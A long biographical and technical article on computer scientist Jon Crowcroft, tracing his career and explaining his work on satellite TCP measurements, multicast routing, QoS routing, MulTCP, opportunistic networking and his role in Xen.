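# Jon Crowcroft: his career in computer networking and his route to data governance and AI

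## Who is Jon Crowcroft, and what posts and honours has he held?

Jon Crowcroft (born 1957) is a British computer scientist who has worked on the Internet since 1981, first at University College London (UCL) and since 2001 as Marconi Professor of Communications Systems at the University of Cambridge. He later turned to personal data, decentralised computing and the governance of AI, partly through the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

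### Packets, protocols and routers

A packet is a small block of data that a network forwards independently of the others in the same exchange. A three-megabyte photograph travels over the Internet as about two thousand packets, each with a piece of the picture and a short header that includes the sender's and receiver's addresses. A router is a computer that joins two or more networks. It reads the destination address on each packet that arrives, looks up which neighbouring machine is on the way there, and forwards the packet to it. A packet from London to Pisa may cross a dozen routers, and none of them needs a map of the whole route.

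This arrangement is cheap and sturdy, but it loses packets. A router that receives packets faster than it can send them on keeps them in a queue, and it discards packets when the queue is full. Others arrive in the wrong order. The computers at the two ends therefore need a protocol, a set of agreed rules for exchanging data. The Internet uses many protocols, in layers. The Internet Protocol (IP) fixes the form of the packet and its addresses. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on top of IP in the two end computers. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends whatever goes unacknowledged. TCP also makes the sender slow down when packets go missing, because a missing packet usually means a router on the path is crowded.

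Crowcroft's main research topics, according to the University of Cambridge's short biography of him, are scalable multicast routing, practical traffic management, and deployable end-to-end protocols. Multicast sends one stream to many receivers, with the network copying packets only where paths divide. End-to-end protocols, such as TCP, run in the computers at the edges of the network rather than in the routers between them.

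### From physics to University College London

Crowcroft took a degree in physics at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1979, then an MSc in computing at UCL in 1981, according to *Jon Crowcroft's Home Page*. In *Interview with Jon Crowcroft* (2013), published by IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid where he was a visiting researcher, he recalled that he was programming a router near the end of the master's course when a member of the faculty came up and offered him a job, which he accepted on the spot.

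When Crowcroft joined it, the Internet was a research programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Two years earlier Vint Cerf, then the programme manager, had set up a small committee to advise him on technical questions. Students on the UCL course had used the network, but it was so new that, as Crowcroft told IMDEA Networks, nobody else he spoke to in Europe had any idea what they were doing. From London, he put his own programs on machines in Pisa, at a laboratory of the Italian national research council, and in Oslo, at the research centre of the Norwegian telephone company. None of it struck him as clever, and "we didn't even realise that it might be important," he said. For about ten years he got blank looks when he tried to explain his work at dinner, until the World Wide Web gave people outside engineering research something they could see. He was recalling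 this thirty years later, and his dates are loose ("about 1981"), but his account of the machines in Italy and Norway fits other records of the group he had joined.

Peter Kirstein led that group. He won the 1999 SIGCOMM Award, a lifetime prize in networking, for his "deployment of international testbeds" (working experimental networks built across borders), according to ACM SIGCOMM's *SIGCOMM Award Recipients*. In *Professor Peter Kirstein CBE*, a nomination published by the British Computer Society, Crowcroft praised him for choosing a technical direction only after he had understood and documented how the alternatives performed. Crowcroft's Cambridge biography describes his own preference as a "build and learn" style of research, which he could have picked up in Kirstein's group.

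Kirstein also supervised Crowcroft's doctorate. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jonathan Andrew Crowcroft* dates it to 1993, twelve years after he joined the staff, and gives the thesis title as *Lightweight protocols for distributed systems*. He was by then well into a career that normally starts with a PhD. IETF's *Jon Crowcroft* lists twelve RFCs, the first two from 1990 and 1992. RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the Internet's standards, publishes its specifications and advice. One of Crowcroft's own students, Paul Francis, finished a doctorate in 1994.

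Crowcroft became professor of networked systems at UCL and held the chair until the end of September 2001, according to his autobiographical note, *Prof. Dr. Jon Crowcroft*. When he left, BT, DARPA, the European Union, Sprint and Nortel were funding his projects, on subjects from traffic engineering to Internet telephony, and he was on the editorial teams of five journals, according to *Trusted and QoS-Aware Provision of Application Services*, on the website of the European research project TAPAS.

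### Cambridge

The Marconi chair began in October 2001, which Crowcroft likes to point out was almost exactly a hundred years after Guglielmo Marconi's first transatlantic wireless signal. The university and Crowcroft both call it a chair of "Communications Systems". Some biographies, including the one in the IMDEA interview, give "Networked Systems" instead, which seems to be a mix-up with the UCL title.

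Mark Handley, a former PhD student of Crowcroft's, succeeded him at UCL, and the Royal Society's *Mark Handley* gives Handley the same title, Professor of Networked Systems. The handover was probably not immediate, because Handley was still at ICIR, a research centre in California, when he joined the Internet Architecture Board in 2003. The board's records show that he moved to UCL during a term that ended in 2005.

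Crowcroft still describes himself as Marconi Professor on his home page, which he last edited on 28 March 2026. He is also a fellow of Wolfson College, Cambridge, and a visiting professor at Imperial College London, in the Department of Computing and in I-X, the college's AI initiative. He is "researcher-at-large" at the Turing Institute, where he chaired the programme committee from 2016 to 2018. He also advises a few outside bodies, including Matrix, an open messaging protocol, and the Foundation for Information Policy Research.

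### Boards, committees and students

According to the Internet Architecture Board's (IAB) table of past members, Crowcroft served on the board from 1996 to 2002, first while at UCL and later at Cambridge. The board descends from Cerf's small advisory committee of 1979. According to the IAB's *A Brief History of the Internet Advisory / Activities / Architecture Board*, a reorganisation in 1992 gave the IETF and its steering group a larger and more independent part in approving standards. The IAB remained responsible for long-range technical direction, so Crowcroft could influence how the Internet should develop but could not personally decide what went into it. His colleagues on the board included Steve Deering and Radia Perlman, both major figures in routing.

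The Centre for Science and Policy, which brings researchers and officials together at Cambridge, says in *Professor Jon Crowcroft* that he attended the first 50 IETF meetings. "Most of the first 50" may be safer, because the earliest meetings, from 1986, drew mainly on US government agencies and their contractors and researchers. The same biography describes him as "general chair for the ACM SIGCOMM 95-99". SIGCOMM is the data communications group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, and also the name of the group's annual conference. It is therefore unclear whether he chaired the group, the conference five years running, or something in between. According to IETF records, he held no active role there in July 2026.

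He has done committee work for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, almost continuously since 2014, mostly judging candidates, fellowships and prizes. The Royal Society's *Professor Jon Crowcroft FREng FRS* also lists him in a working group on privacy-enhancing technologies (2018 to 2019) and a group on explainable AI (2019 to 2024). These are early signs in the public record of where his interests were going.

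Crowcroft's *PhD Family Tree of Jon's* lists 60 people, including himself. He marks eight of the others as students he second-supervised, or whom a colleague mainly supervised or took over, which leaves about fifty. This roughly matches the Centre for Science and Policy's biography, which gives "over 45" PhD students, as well as over 150 master's students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only five because it depends on people submitting entries.

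The list shows who else was working on the subjects for which Crowcroft later won prizes. Tony Ballardie wrote his thesis on Core Based Trees, a method of multicast routing, and Handley wrote his on the organisation of multicast. Zheng Wang studied the evolution of TCP, and Francis proposed a new Internet architecture that, by Crowcroft's account, became part of IPv6, the current version of the Internet Protocol. At Cambridge, Pan Hui worked on "pocket switched networking", a form of opportunistic networking in which devices pass data to each other when the people carrying them happen to meet, without a permanent end-to-end connection. Several of these people became professors, and others went to Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Amazon.

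### Honours

Crowcroft is a Fellow of six learned or professional bodies. Among the main ones, the Royal Academy of Engineering elected him first. The TAPAS biography lists him as a Fellow of the academy (FREng) when he was "just moving" to Cambridge and still on the IAB, which puts the election no later than early 2002. It lists him as only a member of the ACM and a Senior Member of the IEEE, the international engineering society, which made him a Fellow in its class of 2004.

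Biographers date Crowcroft's ACM fellowship to either 2002 or 2003. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, named 31 Fellows inducted in April 2002, which brought the total to 442. Its later list, *ACM Fellows*, named 30 for the ceremony of June 2004, by which time the total was 498. ACM must therefore have admitted another 26 people in between. Crowcroft is on neither list, but he appears, without a year, in the complete roll of Fellows that ACM (2024) printed in an awards booklet. He most likely belonged to the class of 2002 and was inducted in 2003, which would make both dates right. ACM gives the fellowship for outstanding technical and professional achievements in information technology, a standard too general to show which of his work earned it.

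The three later honours are more specific. In 2009 ACM SIGCOMM gave him the SIGCOMM Award, which recognises lifetime contributions to communication networks, for pioneering work on multimedia and group communications, meaning sound and video over the Internet and exchanges among many parties at once. The rest of the citation is about his personal qualities: his "endless enthusiasm and energy", the ideas he gave away freely, and his "always being outside the box". Most other winners' citations are a sentence about protocols or performance. Kirstein, who supervised Crowcroft, won the award in 1999, and Handley, whom Crowcroft supervised, won it in 2019, so three academic generations from UCL have now received it.

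The Royal Society elected him a Fellow (FRS) on 3 May 2013. Its announcement credited him with work that shaped the Internet's growth, and singled out techniques that later made rural broadband possible (Royal Society, 2013). These techniques came from his work on linking networks by satellite. Crowcroft also cared about how the technology was used. When asked about the future of the Internet in the IMDEA interview that February, he said the first goal was fast wireless access everywhere, at a price that people outside cities and rich countries could afford.

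Two months after the election, on 17 July 2013, the University of Cambridge (2013) announced that Crowcroft had won the 2014 IEEE Internet Award. Some accounts may therefore date the award to 2013. IEEE (2014) gave it for both research in Internet protocols and the teaching of them. The citation covers multicast, transport (getting data reliably from one end to the other), quality of service (giving some traffic better treatment than the rest), security, mobility and opportunistic networking. Handley, whom Crowcroft had supervised, won the same award in 2012.

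The bodies that have honoured Crowcroft differ somewhat on how much credit to give him. The Royal Society's profile page describes him as the founder of opportunistic networking, while the IEEE booklet calls him only "a champion" of it. The booklet gives him more credit for multicast, tracing the centrepiece of modern multicast routing to his ideas of the late 1980s. Short citations like these are written to praise one person and leave out co-authors. Ballardie, Handley and Hui all wrote theses in the same areas, so the citations are good evidence of Crowcroft's standing among his peers but weaker evidence of who invented what.

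## What did he contribute to Internet protocols at UCL?

### The transatlantic satellite link

In the 1980s Crowcroft worked on the Atlantic Packet Satellite Network (SATNET), which connected research networks in Europe and the United States. UCL was linked to the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the Internet, before his career began. Kirstein (1998) dates that link to July 1973 in *Early Experiences with the ARPANET and INTERNET in the UK*. By the mid-1980s SATNET had four packet switches on the ground sharing two 64-kilobit-per-second satellite channels. Routers joined the switches to local networks and to the ARPANET.

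People who logged in to distant computers or fetched files over SATNET met long delays, and opinions differed on the cause. In early 1985 six organisations, including UCL, formed a task force to find it. *Distributed Testing and Measurement across the Atlantic Packet Satellite Network (SATNET)* (Seo, Crowcroft and colleagues, 1988) reported the results. A signal took about 0.26 seconds to cross via the satellite. Before sending each packet, the switch also had to broadcast a reservation for time on the channel, which required a second crossing. With queues and processing, a packet took at least 0.6 seconds and about 0.8 on average, so a packet and its acknowledgement together took around 1.6 seconds.

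Long delays limit TCP's throughput because a sender may have only a certain amount of unacknowledged data, called the window, in transit at once. A connection therefore cannot carry more than one window per round trip. With a window of 4,096 bytes and a round trip of 1.6 seconds, the maximum is about 20 kilobits per second, although SATNET had 74 available for traffic between its routers. Filling the link would take a window of nearly 15,000 bytes. On a land line with a round trip of a tenth of a second, the 4,096-byte window would allow over 300 kilobits per second.

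Delay also makes it hard for a sender to tell when a packet is lost. A sender that resends too soon fills a slow channel with duplicates of packets whose acknowledgements are still in transit, while one that waits too long leaves the channel idle. SATNET lost about 0.3% of its largest packets to transmission errors even when it was not busy, and a sender that treats every loss as congestion will slow down unnecessarily.

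UCL mostly contributed tools. Its researchers wrote a program that sent random data through a TCP connection as fast as possible, and a version of TCP in which the experimenter could set the window, the packet size and the retransmission timer. Other members of the task force tested the layers beneath TCP. With 256-byte packets, the switches reached 71 kilobits per second, close to the theoretical 75. With 52-byte packets, they reached only 26 of a theoretical 36 because their processors could not keep up, so the satellite was not the only problem. The task force found and corrected several faults that had reduced throughput or lost packets.

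The Royal Society credits Crowcroft's satellite work with helping to bring broadband to remote areas, but it gives no dates and names no system. The SATNET paper, on which he was the second of five authors, shows him measuring and improving how Internet protocols ran over a satellite. That was useful groundwork for rural broadband, but it was done much earlier and at much lower speeds, and the Royal Society may have had later work in mind as well.

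### Core Based Trees

Crowcroft's best-known work from the 1990s is on multicast, where router memory was the scarce resource. The multicast methods of the time, which Steve Deering had devised in the late 1980s, built a separate delivery tree from each sender to all the receivers in a group. A router therefore needed an entry for every pair of sender and group. The most widely used protocol first sent a new sender's packets almost everywhere. Routers with no group members nearby then sent back a "prune" message to stop the flow, but they had to store a record of it, so even they used memory on the group.

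In *Core Based Trees (CBT)*, Ballardie, Francis and Crowcroft (1993) proposed a single tree for each multicast group, shared by all its senders. One router acts as the core. When a computer joins the group, its local router sends a join request along the ordinary route towards the core. The request stops at the first router that already belongs to the tree. That router sends back an acknowledgement, and each router the acknowledgement passes through joins the tree. A sender outside the tree sends ordinary packets addressed to the core. When they reach the tree, its routers copy them along every branch. Routers outside the tree need not store anything about the group, or even support multicast.

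For *N* groups with *S* senders each, a router may need up to *S* × *N* entries with per-sender trees but only *N* with shared trees. *Core Based Trees (CBT) Multicast Routing Architecture* (Ballardie, 1997) includes a rough comparison in which 100 groups with 20 senders each need 2,000 entries with per-sender trees and 100 with shared trees. In the largest case, 1,000 groups of 60 members who all send need 60,000 entries with per-sender trees and 1,000 with shared trees.

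The drawback of a shared tree is a longer route. If two members are in Edinburgh and Glasgow and the core is in London, their packets to each other have to travel south until the two branches meet, possibly in London itself. *CBT Multicast Architecture* (Ballardie, 1996) summarises simulations by Harris Corporation in which per-sender trees delivered packets 13% to 31% faster than shared trees. Shared trees also concentrate traffic on the core and the links next to it, especially in large groups where many members send. The Harris results suggested adding more cores as groups grow.

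If the core fails, the tree can break apart, so each group needs backup cores. Someone also has to choose the core, and no fast method is known for finding the best place for it in a network whose membership keeps changing. Ballardie and colleagues thought a manual "best guess" would usually do. Four years later, Ballardie still called finding cores by far the most controversial and difficult part of shared-tree multicast. A rival protocol, PIM Sparse Mode, also used shared trees but let a group change to per-sender trees where delay mattered. The designers of Core Based Trees rejected that compromise because it would have brought back the memory problem. The IETF published their design as an experimental protocol, a step short of a standard.

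Ballardie, Crowcroft's PhD student, deserves most of the credit for Core Based Trees. The 1993 paper lists him as "principal author", and Ballardie later thanked Paul Francis for the brainstorming sessions that started the work. The idea of a shared tree came from David Wall's 1980 Stanford thesis. The IEEE's awards booklet traces modern multicast routing to Crowcroft's ideas of the late 1980s, but the earliest draft cited here, *Core Based Trees (CBT)* by Ballardie, Tsuchiya (Francis's earlier surname) and Crowcroft, dates from December 1992. Crowcroft was working on multicast by 1988, when he and K. Paliwoda published a paper on a multicast transport protocol, according to his *Complete Bibliography* (2013). Transport is a different problem from routing, but he may have had ideas about routing that he did not publish.

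### Quality-of-service routing

Sound and video need a network path with enough spare capacity and a short enough delay. A video call, for example, may need at least 4 megabits per second to spare and a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. In their 1996 paper *Quality of Service Routing for Supporting Multimedia Applications*, Wang and Crowcroft asked which combinations of such requirements a router could handle in a reasonable time.

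How hard it is to find a path that meets several requirements depends on how the properties of its links combine. Delay and cost add up along the path. The probability that a packet gets through is the product of the probabilities for each link. A path's bandwidth is that of its narrowest link. Wang and Crowcroft proved that finding a path is NP-complete when it must meet two or more requirements on properties that add or multiply, in any combination. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network, and that such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other hard problems.

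Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums, into a routing problem. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4 add up to 14, so each group must add up to 7. The matching network has five nodes in a row, and each number has a pair of links joining one node to the next. One link in the pair has a cost of 10 and no delay. The other has a delay equal to the number and a cost of 10 minus the number, so for 3 it has a delay of 3 and a cost of 7. The routing problem is to find a path with a total delay of at most 7 and a total cost of at most 33. A path's total cost is 40 minus its total delay, so it meets both limits only if its delay is exactly 7. One such path takes the slower links for 3 and 4 and the links without delay for 5 and 2. An algorithm that could always find such paths quickly could therefore also split any set of numbers quickly.

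This result concerns the worst case. In the proof, cost and delay trade off exactly on every link, which is unlikely in a real network. Wang and Crowcroft also noted that earlier methods could work when the numbers had a small range. Still, a routing protocol for the whole Internet needs a method that won't become too slow on a difficult network.

Bandwidth plus delay is easy, because a path is wide enough exactly when every link in it is. A router can discard all the links that are too narrow and look for the shortest path among the rest. Suppose the video call has to go from A to D in this network:

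| Link | Spare bandwidth (Mbit/s) | Delay (ms) | Wide enough for 4 Mbit/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| B–D | 2 | 10 | No |
| A–C | 8 | 20 | Yes |
| B–C | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| C–D | 6 | 25 | Yes |

The fastest path is A–B–D, at 20 milliseconds, but the B–D link has too little bandwidth. The two remaining paths are A–B–C–D, at 40 milliseconds, and A–C–D, at 45. The first is faster and meets the 50-millisecond limit. If the limit were 35, the router could stop searching, since even the fastest remaining path would be too slow. The search takes about as much computation as ordinary shortest-path routing.

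This method suits a sender that works out a whole path for one call. Routers that prepare their tables in advance can't take each call's needs into account, so Wang and Crowcroft proposed choosing the path with the most bandwidth, and the one with the shortest delay if several tie. In the example, that is A–C–D, which can carry 6 megabits per second, while A–B–C–D can carry 5. They put bandwidth first because a shortage of it causes long queues and lost packets, whereas the extra delay of a longer path is predictable. They also proved that this choice never sends packets round in a loop once the routers' tables are consistent.

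Besides finding a good path, the scheme needed the network to reserve capacity along it. Integrated Services, the main architecture for such guarantees, never became widespread. *RD Network Services*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that early retrospectives attributed this to the complexity of maintaining guarantees for each flow in busy backbone routers.

### MulTCP

In *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP* (1998), Crowcroft and Oechslin tried to give some traffic better treatment without reserving capacity for it. Their test case was Britain's national web cache, a set of servers that kept copies of popular pages so that fewer requests crossed a crowded link to the United States. They wanted users who paid more to get a larger share of that link.

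TCP connections with similar round-trip times get roughly equal shares of a congested router's capacity. MulTCP is a modified TCP in which one connection behaves like *N* ordinary ones. Ordinary TCP adds one packet to its window each round trip and halves the window after a loss. MulTCP adds *N* packets per round trip and reduces its window *w* to *w*(1 − 1/(2*N*)) after a loss. With *N* = 4, a window of 40 falls to 35, whereas ordinary TCP would reduce it to 20. The reduction is smaller because four separate connections would have windows of about 10 each, and a single lost packet would reduce only one of them to 5. MulTCP then regains its old window in about two round trips, while ordinary TCP takes twenty.

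In simulations with 20 other connections on the same link, MulTCP got about *N* times the normal share for values of *N* up to 2. At higher values, most versions levelled off at about 2.5 times the normal share because bursts of packet loss made the connection stall, whereas four separate connections would rarely all stall at once. A version with selective acknowledgements, which tell the sender exactly which packets are missing, got about *N* times the normal share up to about *N* = 10.

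Any user can raise *N* and take capacity from everybody else. If all users do it, each ordinary share shrinks and more packets are lost, so people raise *N* again until the network collapses. Crowcroft and Oechslin called this "hyperinflation" and accepted that fear of it was justified. They proposed charging for each connection according to its *N* and its duration. Users have only so much money, so a network provider could keep losses down by setting the price of a share high enough. They drew on work by the mathematician Frank Kelly and colleagues, who had shown that if people pay in this way and each picks the weight that suits them best, the total benefit to all users is as large as possible. The result holds for traffic where more bandwidth always helps, but each extra amount helps less than the last.

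Charging works only if the provider can check what *N* a connection uses. The provider cannot infer this from speed alone, because a bottleneck elsewhere may slow an aggressive connection. Crowcroft and Oechslin suggested that senders declare their *N* at the start, and that providers inspect random connections and penalise cheats. They admitted that checking every connection was too complex, and suspected that policing would scale badly even though MulTCP scaled well. Their plan for the existing Internet also reserved some capacity for ordinary traffic in a separate queue, which gave up some of the simplicity they wanted. The economic part of the proposal is therefore less convincing than the technical part.

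MulTCP started a line of research. Gevros, Risso and Kirstein wrote in *Analysis of a Method for Differential TCP Service* that they knew of no other work that had tried to differentiate services in TCP rather than in routers. A later IETF draft describes MulTCP as the first and best-known protocol of its kind, and lists improved versions by other people.

### Internet conferencing and the fate of multicast

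Voice and video conferencing was one of the main uses that Ballardie and colleagues had in mind for multicast. In a ten-person video conference, multicast lets each computer send one copy of its picture and sound instead of nine.

Crowcroft was early to work on multimedia conferencing. His bibliography lists two papers from 1991, one with Kirstein and D. Timm on multimedia conferencing over international packet networks and one with M. d'Inverno on the design of a conferencing system. From 1995 Mark Handley's name comes first on the main papers. Handley, Ian Wakeman and Crowcroft published a protocol for controlling conferences that year. In 1997 Handley and Crowcroft followed it with a text editor that many people could share over the MBone, the part of the Internet that supported multicast. In 1999 they described an architecture for very large conferences with Carsten Bormann and Jörg Ott.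 Handley also co-wrote two protocols that Internet telephony still uses, the Session Description Protocol, which lists the media in a call, and the Session Initiation Protocol, which sets up the call. Crowcroft is not an author of either. The order of names is only a rough guide to who did what, but it suggests that Crowcroft helped start the work and Handley took the lead within a few years.

Multicast did not spread as the UCL group had expected. Crowcroft, Tyson and Mortier (2020) wrote in *Redhouse Gases* that it was "still used very little", although it could save some large content providers a good deal of bandwidth. In their account, which they described as personal and "potentially revisionist", engineers came to see letting anyone send to any group as dangerous. The IETF moved towards forms of multicast with a single approved source. This change removed the main advantage of Core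 Based Trees, because with one sender per group, a per-sender tree needs no more router entries than a shared one.

Large content providers mostly use content distribution networks instead of multicast. These networks keep copies of films and other material on servers near the viewers, and pass live streams from server to server in software, without multicast support in the routers. The stored copies also serve people who watch at different times. Multicast cannot easily do this because it saves bandwidth only when many people want the same packets at once.

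## What was his part in opportunistic networking, Xen and unikernels?

### Messages carried in pockets

In his work at UCL, Crowcroft assumed that a chain of working links joined the sender to the receiver. At Cambridge he also studied how devices could communicate when no such chain existed. In opportunistic networking, a phone stores a message while its owner moves around, then forwards it by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi when another device comes within range. For example, a hiker with no signal could send a photograph by having her phone copy it to a passing cyclist's phone, which would upload it in the next village. *Pocket Switched Networks*, by Chaintreau, Hui and colleagues, treated people's movements as a second way of moving data, alongside radio.

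Ordinary Internet protocols work badly when devices can exchange data only during chance meetings. TCP relies on getting an acknowledgement soon after it sends data, and routers need routes that last longer than a chance meeting. A phone without an Internet connection can't even look up the address for a name, because the directory is on a distant server.

Haggle was a project to design mobile devices for these conditions. An email program normally opens a connection to a particular server and fails if it can't reach that server. With Haggle, the program passes on the message and the recipient's identity, and Haggle picks from the available connections, including those through a stranger's phone. Nine people wrote a 2007 paper on the design, with Jing Su as first author and Crowcroft seventh. Crowcroft's bibliography also lists a 2010 paper on using Haggle for an electronic triage tag, a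 device that records how urgently a disaster casualty needs treatment.

### How often people meet

The usefulness of such a network depends on how long people go between meetings. *Impact of Human Mobility on the Design of Opportunistic Forwarding Algorithms* (Chaintreau, Hui et al., 2006) measured this. Crowcroft was the third of its six authors, who came from Cambridge, Intel and Thomson. They gave small Bluetooth recorders called iMotes to three groups of people and added three sets of records from other universities. For each pair of devices, they measured the time from the end of one contact to the start of the next.

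| Who carried the devices | Devices | Days | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and interns at Intel in Cambridge | 8 | 3 | 0.9 |
| A research group at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory | 12 | 5 | 0.9 |
| People at the INFOCOM 2005 conference in Miami | 41 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Students in Toronto | 23 | 16 | 0.9 |
| Wi-Fi users at UC San Diego | 273 | 77 | 0.3 |
| Wi-Fi users at Dartmouth | 6,648 | 114 | 0.3 |

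The Wi-Fi records are the weakest evidence. They show only which access point a device was using or could detect, so the researchers assumed that two devices near the same access point could communicate with each other. People also leave laptops on desks, so a laptop's movements do not always match its owner's.

The exponent, α, describes how quickly long gaps become rare. In all six groups, the share of gaps longer than a time *t* fell roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−α</sup>, a pattern called a power law, over a range from a few minutes to most of a day or longer. At the conference, where α was 0.4, about 76% of the gaps that lasted one hour also lasted two, and 57% lasted four. Most earlier models of moving devices implied exponential decay. In such a model, if half of the gaps that lasted one hour also lasted two, only an eighth would last four.

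A message created at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap between meetings than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the day. The wait until a given pair next meets therefore has a smaller exponent, α − 1, than the gaps themselves. Extra copies help because the message is late only if every carrier is late. If *m* people who move independently each hold a copy, the probabilities that each is still waiting multiply, and the exponent of the wait becomes *m*(α − 1). The average wait is finite only if this exponent is more than 1.

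This gives a simple rule for the number of copies:

- If α is more than 2, one copy is enough for a finite expected delay.
- If α is between 1 and 2, the sender needs more than 1/(α − 1) copies. With α = 1.4, for example, that means three copies, in a network of at least six devices.
- If α is 1 or less, no forwarding scheme has a finite expected delay. Even flooding, in which every device copies every message to every device it meets, fails.

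All six groups had exponents below 1, the range in which the expected delay is infinite. Most messages may still arrive within the hour, but a few take so long that the average grows without limit. The proof also relies on big simplifications, such as treating each pair of people as meeting independently of other pairs, when people who share an office often arrive at the same time.

The proof's most doubtful assumption, as Chaintreau and colleagues pointed out, is that the power law continues forever. A three-day experiment can't record a four-day gap, so they could not tell whether the odd behaviour at the far end of their graphs came from the people or from the length of the experiment.

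A year later, Karagiannis, Le Boudec and Vojnović (2007), in *Power Law and Exponential Decay of Inter Contact Times between Mobile Devices*, examined six sets of records, including the San Diego and INFOCOM ones. They also used much longer records, covering sixteen months of contacts between phones at MIT and six months of GPS positions of cars in an American city. The gaps between contacts followed a power law up to about half a day, after which the frequency of longer gaps fell exponentially. They found that this drop came from people's behaviour. A likely reason is that people keep going back to the same few places, as the time a device took to return to the place it visited most followed the same two-part pattern.

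With an exponential tail, the average gap is finite, so the expected delay is too. Karagiannis and colleagues said the earlier result might be "overly pessimistic", which seems fair, though slightly understated. They also showed that very simple models, such as one in which devices move at random around a ring of sites, produce the same two-part curve. So the 2006 paper's call for new models of movement was also too strong.

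The measurements remain valid, and they still matter because the power law covers the first half day, when most people would want their message to arrive. The average gap can also be long even when it is finite. At MIT, the mean gap between Bluetooth contacts of the same pair was 87 hours.

### BUBBLE Rap

The schemes in the 2006 study were "naive" because a device took no account of which others it had met before. Chaintreau and colleagues suggested that devices could share their recent contacts and choose carriers more carefully. Pan Hui, Crowcroft's doctoral student, took up the idea. *Bubble Rap*, an early report by Hui and Crowcroft, started from the facts that people mix mostly within communities and that some people are much more popular than others. *BUBBLE Rap*, by Hui, Crowcroft and Yoneki, describes the full method, which was first presented in 2008.

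Each person has an overall popularity score and another score within each community they belong to. Outside the recipient's community, a message moves to people with higher overall scores, because they are more likely to meet somebody from that community. Once inside, it stays there and moves to people with higher local scores. Suppose Ann, who works in a physics laboratory, has a message for Eve, whom she never meets but who sings in a choir:

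| Meeting | Does the message pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (overall score 2) meets Bob (5) | Yes | Bob is more popular overall |
| Bob (5) meets Gus (4) | No | Gus is less popular overall |
| Bob (5) meets Cat (8) | Yes | Cat is more popular overall |
| Cat (8) meets Dan (3) | Yes | Dan sings in Eve's choir |
| Dan meets Bob again | No | Bob is not in the choir |
| Dan (choir score 2) meets Fay (choir score 6) | Yes | Fay is more popular in the choir |
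| Fay meets Eve | Yes | Eve is the recipient |

One score isn't enough when Cat meets Dan. Dan is less popular than Cat, so a method that used only overall popularity would leave the message with her, and she may never meet Eve despite knowing many other people.

Hui and his co-authors tested BUBBLE Rap by replaying recorded contacts between real people. They compared it with PROPHET, an established method in which each device estimates from past meetings how likely it is to meet the recipient. BUBBLE Rap delivered a similar share of messages with roughly half as many transmissions per message created. Flooding delivers as many messages as any method could, but it needs far more transmissions.

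A replay can't show whether people would put up with the system. Forwarding messages towards popular people drains their batteries first, and they get little in return. Devices must also work out communities and scores without a central server. Hui and colleagues proposed ways to do this, such as estimating a device's popularity from the number of others it has met recently.

The Royal Society's statement that Crowcroft "founded" opportunistic networking is hard to reconcile with the 2006 paper, which cites earlier work by other people on flooding and on relaying through moving devices. One of the schemes it analyses, in which a sender gives each message to the first device it meets, came from Matthias Grossglauser and David Tse. Crowcroft and his co-authors replaced assumptions about movement with measurements of real people, and then used social ties to choose carriers. Chaintreau and Hui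 are the first authors of the main papers, so the IEEE's description of Crowcroft as "a champion" of the field fits the record better.

### Xen

Crowcroft's part in Xen is easy to overstate, because Xen became one of the best-known pieces of software from his laboratory while he was a professor there. It is a hypervisor, software that lets several operating systems share one physical machine while keeping them apart. With it, a company can rent out parts of one large computer to many customers, each of whom gets what looks like a separate machine.

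This was difficult because an operating system expects full control of its computer. It uses privileged instructions, for example to decide which program may use which part of the memory. A hypervisor has to intercept these, or one customer could read another's data. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers of the time, some privileged instructions did nothing when a program without full privileges tried them, and did not alert the hypervisor. VMware, the main commercial rival, handled this by rewriting the operating system's code as it ran, which took extra work.

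*Xen and the Art of Virtualization* (Barham, Dragovic and colleagues, 2003) describes Xen, a hypervisor that uses paravirtualisation, which means adapting the guest operating system to cooperate with the hypervisor. The x86 has four levels of privilege. Xen takes the highest, the guest system moves down to the next, and applications stay at the lowest. To change its memory tables, the guest sends a request to Xen, which checks that the memory belongs to that guest and then makes the change. The guest can batch these requests to save time. Adapting Linux took about 3,000 new or changed lines, 1.36% of its x86 code, and applications needed no changes.

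The designers aimed to run 100 virtual machines on one server. With 128 of them all computing at once, the server did 7.5% less work than ordinary Linux running the same number of programs. To test how well Xen isolated virtual machines from each other, the designers ran a database and a web server in two of them while two others ran programs meant to use up the disk, memory and processor. The database lost only 4% of its performance and the web server 2%. The same test on ordinary Linux made the computer unusable.

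Crowcroft is not one of the nine authors listed on Barham and colleagues' Xen paper, or one of the four people they thank. Ian Pratt and others had proposed the wider project, XenoServers, before Crowcroft came to Cambridge. Reed, Pratt and colleagues (1999) described servers that would run strangers' code and charge them for the resources it used. In its official account of Xen's impact, the University of Cambridge names Steven Hand and Pratt as the key researchers, later joined by Keir Fraser. Pratt and Hand held the two research grants it lists, together worth about £458,000. The three men founded XenSource, which Citrix bought in 2007 for $500 million. By 2013, Amazon and several other large providers were running their rented servers on Xen.

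Crowcroft was connected to the XenoServer work through a related project, FutureGrid, which studied large distributed systems for science and built its applications on the XenoServer software. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Futuregrid* page names him as principal investigator. The Laboratory's *Xenoservers* page lists FutureGrid among its sources of funding, so a grant he led helped pay for the work. But that page names Pratt as the principal investigator, and the Laboratory's *Xenoservers project staff and students* page does not list Crowcroft in the team. According to the Laboratory's list of publications, he wrote a 2005 paper with David Spence, Hand and Tim Harris on where to place programs across a network of such servers.

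He also helped explain Xen to a wider audience. *The Inevitability of Xen*, an August 2005 magazine article by Crowcroft, Fraser and colleagues, describes a system that "we have developed" at Cambridge. His name comes first, but the order is alphabetical, and the article's biographical notes identify Pratt as the lead researcher "since its inception". The evidence shows that Crowcroft was a senior colleague who helped to fund and promote the work, but gives no reason to call him Xen's inventor.

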